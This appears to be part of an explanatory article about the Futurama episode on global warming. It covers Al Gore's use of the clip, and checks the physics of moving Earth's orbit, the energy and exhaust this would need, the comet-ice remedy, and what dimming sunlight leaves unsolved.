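Gore also used the clip in his live talks. In *A Terrifying Message from Al Gore* (2006), a post on a Harvard blog, an audience member remembered him using it "quite memorably" at the university. When Richard von Busack (2006) asked him in *Bringing the Heat* where he got the clip, Gore credited his daughter Kristin. He said she had heard him talk about global warming all her life, introduced the idea into the script, and worked in the small team that made the sequence. Ehasz has the writing credit, but a staff of writers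 usually works on a television script together, so Gore's account could still be true.

Gore told Jeffrey Anderson, in *The Last Forecast*, that the film has so much humour partly for his own sake, because he had lived with the subject for so long. The cartoon also helped him reach young people. In *Al Gore's inconvenient truth*, published in the Sacramento weekly SN&R, he told a student reporter that many people the reporter's age did not know he had been vice president, but did know that his head had said "I have ridden the mighty moon worm" on *Futurama*. C-VILLE Weekly's *Al Gore heats up* took the cartoon interlude as a sign of how much he had lightened up since his solemn 1992 book.

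A campaigner might have a better reason to use a cartoon. Pike (2010), in *Enviro-toons*, a dissertation on environmental themes in animation, describes showing journalism students an animal-rights advertisement that ends with footage of slaughter. Several were angry, and one said she could not live up to such standards, "so why bother trying?" Pike draws on the critic Scott Slovic, who thinks a long, strident warning gets attention but can push even sympathetic people into denial. The filmstrip avoids this by giving viewers a foolish narrator to laugh at. Pike's classroom story can't show whether Gore's clip changed anybody's mind.

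Environmentalists had noticed the episode before Gore's film. In 2003 the Environmental Media Association, which gives prizes to films and programmes with an environmental message, nominated it for best television comedy episode, according to The Infosphere's *Environmental Media Awards*. It lost to the *King of the Hill* episode "I Never Promised You an ...". *Futurama* won the same prize in 2000 with "The Problem with Popplers" and in 2011 with "The Futurama Holiday Spectacular".

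After the film came out, environmental websites shared the clip as light relief. DeSmog, which investigates organised climate denial, offered it in *Global warming explained* as "something light for a Friday" and said people were constantly posting it on YouTube. The environmental magazine Grist introduced it simply as the video from Gore's film. On the New Zealand weather site WeatherWatch, *VIDEO CLIPS* put it beside comic clips from *The Simpsons* and Will Ferrell.

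People who saw only the clip got the explanation and the joke about the ice, but not the robots, Mom or the ending. This suited Gore's film, which also covered the problem better than the solutions. SN&R's interviewer complained that the film mentioned few solutions besides efficiency, renewable energy and burying carbon dioxide.

Gore and the makers of *Futurama* also produced a short cartoon, separate from the episode, to advertise the film in 2006. According to The Infosphere's *A Terrifying Message from Al Gore*, Bender interrupts Gore's warning to say that global warming will be good for robots, and Gore beats him with a bat until Bender ends up in a recycling bin.

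### A year one week longer

The extra week is enough to work out the Earth's new orbit. Kepler's third law says that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance. (For an oval orbit, "average distance" here means half the orbit's longest diameter.) A year of 365.25 days becomes one of 372.25, so:

new distance ÷ old distance = (372.25 ÷ 365.25)^(2/3) ≈ 1.0127

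The move leaves the Earth 1.0127 astronomical units from the Sun. One astronomical unit is the Earth's present average distance, about 150 million kilometres, so the planet is 1.9 million kilometres farther out, roughly five times the distance to the Moon.

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the Earth receives about 2.5 per cent less of it. The energy a planet gives off has to balance what it absorbs, and it rises with the fourth power of the planet's temperature in kelvins, so a 2.5 per cent fall in sunlight lowers the temperature by only about 0.6 per cent. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, and without greenhouse gases it would average about 255 K, or −18 °C. A 0.6 per cent drop from there is 1.6 K, or 1.6 °C.

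The Virtuosi's *Futurama Physics* (2011), a post on a physics blog, follows the same steps from a starting temperature of 300 K and finds a drop of about two degrees. In *None Like It Hot*, Evershed, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) calculated a drop of 1.708 K. They were undergraduates at the University of Leicester, where physics students publish short calculations in their own journal and have written about *Futurama*'s climate schemes several times. The group rounded the length of the new year to 372 days and found an orbit 1.515×10¹¹ metres from the Sun. They started from 278.3 K, which assumes the Earth reflects no sunlight, but this hardly affects the answer.

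The same calculation gives a much worse result for Wernstrom's mirror. If the meteor had not stopped it from turning away 40 per cent of the Sun's rays as promised, the Earth would have cooled by about 30 degrees, enough to freeze most of it.

All these figures probably understate the cooling, because the calculations change only the sunlight. On the real Earth, cooler air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and, as one of The Virtuosi's readers noted in the comments, spreading snow reflects more sunlight. In climate models, dimming the Sun by about 2 per cent is roughly enough to cancel the average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, usually estimated at around three degrees. On that basis, the robots' 2.5 per cent would cancel the warming from somewhat more than one doubling.

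Whether that would be enough depends on how hot the Earth had become by 3003. Evershed and colleagues tried two assumptions. If the temperature rose by 0.2 °C every decade from 2016, it would reach 34.6 °C, and the new orbit would make little difference. If the ice drops held the temperature steady from 2063 onwards, it would be about 15.8 °C, and the move would bring it down to 14.1 °C, slightly cooler than in 2016. They preferred the second assumption, but it doesn't fit the plot, in which the robots have to move the Earth because the ice has run out and the temperature is no longer steady.

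In *An Extreme Solution to Global Warming*, another Leicester paper, Clark, Houghton and colleagues (2012) started from the warming instead of the extra week in the year. They calculated how far the Earth would have to move to offset a rise of 6.4 °C in a century, the worst case in the climate projections they used. They worked out how much heat would warm the atmosphere and the top kilometre of the ocean by that amount, then found the orbit where the Earth would receive that much less sunlight. This orbit was 1.23 AU from the Sun, which would require a move nearly twenty times as large as the one in the episode.

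Two of their numbers look wrong. They assumed that only 30 per cent of the sunlight heats the planet, but that appears to be the share the Earth reflects, and it absorbs nearer 70 per cent. They also made the water almost six times too dense, apparently by using the average density of the whole planet. With both numbers corrected, their method gives about 1.013 AU, which is the orbit in the episode. The match is luck, because the method counts only the heat that the ocean and air store and ignores the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space.

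### Energy and exhaust

Evershed and colleagues also calculated that moving the Earth would take 6.48×10³¹ joules. Farnsworth speaks of a billion robots, so each would have to supply 6.48×10²² joules. That is about 300,000 times the energy released by the largest nuclear weapon ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, which released about 2.1×10¹⁷ joules.

That is about twice the change in the Earth's orbital energy. The students counted only gravitational potential energy, which the Earth gains by moving away from the Sun. But a planet in a wider circular orbit also travels more slowly, and the energy of its motion falls by half as much as its potential energy rises, so the total goes up by about 3.3×10³¹ joules. The Virtuosi used the total and got 4×10³¹ joules; the difference is due to rounding. Neither figure includes the energy that the exhaust carries away.

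The correction doesn't make the plan any more practical. The Virtuosi pointed out that if each robot weighed 100 kilograms and turned its entire mass into energy, the billion robots together would yield about 10²⁸ joules, less than a thousandth of the energy required.

The exhaust is a worse problem than the energy. An engine pushes one way by throwing something the other way, and it can move a planet only if what it throws never comes back. If a robot fires a jet of gas straight up, the recoil pushes the Earth down a little. But as the Earth's gravity slows the gas, the gas's gravity pulls the Earth back up. When the gas falls to the ground or mixes into the air, it returns the rest of the momentum it took, and the Earth's orbit is as it was before. To escape, the gas has to leave the ground faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11.2 kilometres per second, and faster still to get through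 the air.

No chemical rocket has an exhaust fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity. In *None Like It Hot II*, Clapton, Meredith and Boulderstone (2011) imagined moving the Earth with the RD-170, a very powerful Soviet rocket engine. Two burns would change the Earth's speed by a total of 118.7 metres per second and widen its orbit by about 0.8 per cent, somewhat less than in the episode. The first burn alone would use 1.18×10²³ kilograms of fuel, more than one and a half times the mass of the Moon. They concluded that the plan was not plausible, but their figures also imply an exhaust speed of only about 3 kilometres per second. At that speed all the exhaust would fall back, so the Earth would not move however much fuel they burned.

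They also mistakenly thought that using more engines would reduce the fuel needed. The amount depends on how fast the exhaust leaves, which is the same for a hundred identical engines as for one, so adding engines would finish the job sooner but wouldn't save fuel.

Crosby, Pearce and colleagues (2017), in *"Crimes of the Hot", Possible or Not?*, considered two fuels, hydrogen and ethanol, the latter a good choice for robots that run on alcohol. They found that the fuel would need a mass of at least 6.11 per cent of the Earth's, and ruled the scheme out. Their verdict is right, but the figure is too low, since even hydrogen rockets have an exhaust speed of only about 4.5 kilometres per second.

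Suppose instead that the robots had much better engines, whose exhaust was still travelling at 11 kilometres per second after escaping the Earth's gravity. To move the Earth into the episode's orbit by the route that needs the least propellant, they would have to expel about 1.7 per cent of the planet's mass. That is some 20,000 times the mass of the atmosphere, or 100 billion tonnes from each robot.

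This spoils one of the episode's better ironies, that pollution saves the world from pollution. Exhaust can move the Earth only if it escapes into space for good, and then it can't warm the planet. If Farnsworth's plan worked, the robots' venting added almost nothing to the greenhouse effect.

### Which way to push

The Virtuosi notes that the robots seem to point their exhaust straight at the Sun. This pushes the Earth directly away from the Sun, which is the obvious direction but a very poor choice.

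After a single push, a planet follows a new closed orbit that passes through the point where it was pushed. So one push can't move the Earth from one circular orbit to a larger one. If the robots push it in the direction it is already travelling, it swings further out, then returns to its old distance a year later. To make the new orbit circular, they have to push it forwards again half an orbit later, at the far point. Clapton and colleagues used this two-burn manoeuvre, which engineers call a Hohmann transfer.

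A push directly away from the Sun produces a more lopsided orbit. The Earth first moves outwards, then falls back past its old distance and spends about half of each year closer to the Sun than it used to be. The Virtuosi drew this orbit but did not work out the average sunlight, and offered "a hundred Quatloos" (an imaginary currency from *Star Trek*) to anyone who did. Average sunlight over a year is proportional to 1 ÷ (a²√(1 − e²)), where a is the average distance in AU and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For this orbit, a is 1.0127 and e is about 0.11, so the average falls by 1.9 per cent.

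All three of these manoeuvres make the year a week longer, if the Earth starts from a circular orbit:

| Manoeuvre | Total push | Distance from the Sun | Average sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forward pushes, half an orbit apart | 0.19 km/s | 1.013 AU all year | 2.5% less |
| One forward push | 0.19 km/s | 1.00 to 1.03 AU | 2.5% less |
| One push away from the Sun | 3.3 km/s | 0.90 to 1.13 AU | 1.9% less |

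(The Virtuosi gives 3.5 kilometres per second for the last of these, again because of rounding.) The robots chose the manoeuvre that needs about eighteen times as much push and cools the Earth least. It would also disrupt the seasons, because the Earth would receive about 24 per cent more sunlight than before at its closest to the Sun and about 21 per cent less at its furthest. Waiting until sunset on the Galápagos, when straight up points backwards along the Earth's path, would have worked much better, but the robots did not have time before Nixon's pulse.

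One reader of The Virtuosi correctly noted that a planet in a wider orbit moves more slowly, but wrongly concluded that a forward push must be a mistake. The Earth needs the push to climb away from the Sun, and it slows down as it climbs.

A push this strong would do terrible damage. The Virtuosi's author assumed it would last an hour, because the programme cuts to a commercial break. To finish in that time, the robots would have to accelerate the Earth at about a tenth of the strength of gravity. World of Weird Things' *futurama's solution to global warming*, a blog post, predicts tsunamis and earthquakes that would devastate whole nations. It suggests instead steering a series of large asteroids close past the Earth, so that their gravity tugs it outwards. This idea is sounder, but the post wrongly describes the asteroids as taking some of the Earth's rotational energy, when the Earth would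 have to gain orbital energy from them.

### The ice cube

Dyer, Lewis and Scrivener (2024), in *Ice to Melt You*, calculated how much ice the filmstrip's remedy would need. They assumed that the top 100 metres of the ocean will have warmed by 1.2 °C by 2100, and divided the heat from that warming by the heat that a kilogram of ice absorbs as it melts. This gave 5.366×10¹⁷ kilograms, about 2 per cent of the Antarctic ice sheet. Halley's Comet has a mass of roughly 2×10¹⁴ kilograms, so the government would need well over 2,000 such comets, even if they were solid ice. The students advised against the plan because the meltwater would raise the sea by about 1.5 metres and flood many low-lying cities.

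The students' calculation leaves out the heat produced when the ice falls to Earth. Anything that falls from deep space arrives at 11 kilometres per second or more, and its kinetic energy turns into heat when it stops. Each kilogram of ice would release at least 63 million joules this way, while melting it would absorb only a third of a million. The ice would therefore deliver nearly 190 times as much heat as the students wanted it to remove.

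Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd* and answers absurd scientific questions from readers, makes this his first objection in *Comet Ice*, where a reader asked about cooling the Earth with a comet. He says a falling comet would heat the Earth 100 times more than it cooled it. His figure is a little lower because he also counts the heat needed to warm a very cold comet to room temperature.

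Munroe then supposes that a magical crane lowers the comet gently into the sea. The water would cool by about a millionth of a degree. But comets contain some carbon dioxide, which would escape as the ice melted and, within a few years, trap more heat than the ice had absorbed. Over centuries, it would trap as much heat as the crash would have produced. The filmstrip's politicians would therefore have made warming worse with every drop, even without the robots' emissions. He suggests making the scheme useful by attaching a generator to the crane. Lowering one comet could supply the world's energy for a year, allowing people to stop burning fossil fuels.

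### What less sunlight leaves unsolved

Moving Earth to a wider orbit would be an unusually pure form of solar geoengineering, because it would dim sunlight evenly over the whole planet, add nothing to the air and never break down. It would still leave much of the damage in place.

Carbon dioxide traps heat and also makes the sea more acidic. The sea absorbs a large share of what people emit, and the gas reacts with the water to form carbonic acid. Since the industrial revolution, the ocean's surface has become roughly 30 per cent more acidic, measured by hydrogen ion concentration. The added acid uses up the carbonate that corals and shellfish need to build their skeletons and shells. Moving the Earth would not remove any of the gas, and cold water dissolves slightly more of it than warm water.

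The cooling would also be spread differently from the warming. Greenhouse gases trap heat day and night, all year, while sunlight is strongest by day, in summer and in the tropics. If less sunlight brought the average temperature back to normal, the tropics would be a little too cool and the poles a little too warm. The world would also get less rain, because evaporation depends heavily on sunlight at the surface.

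If the robots' emissions then doubled the carbon dioxide again, the Earth would need another push nearly as big as the first, and the sea would become even more acidic.
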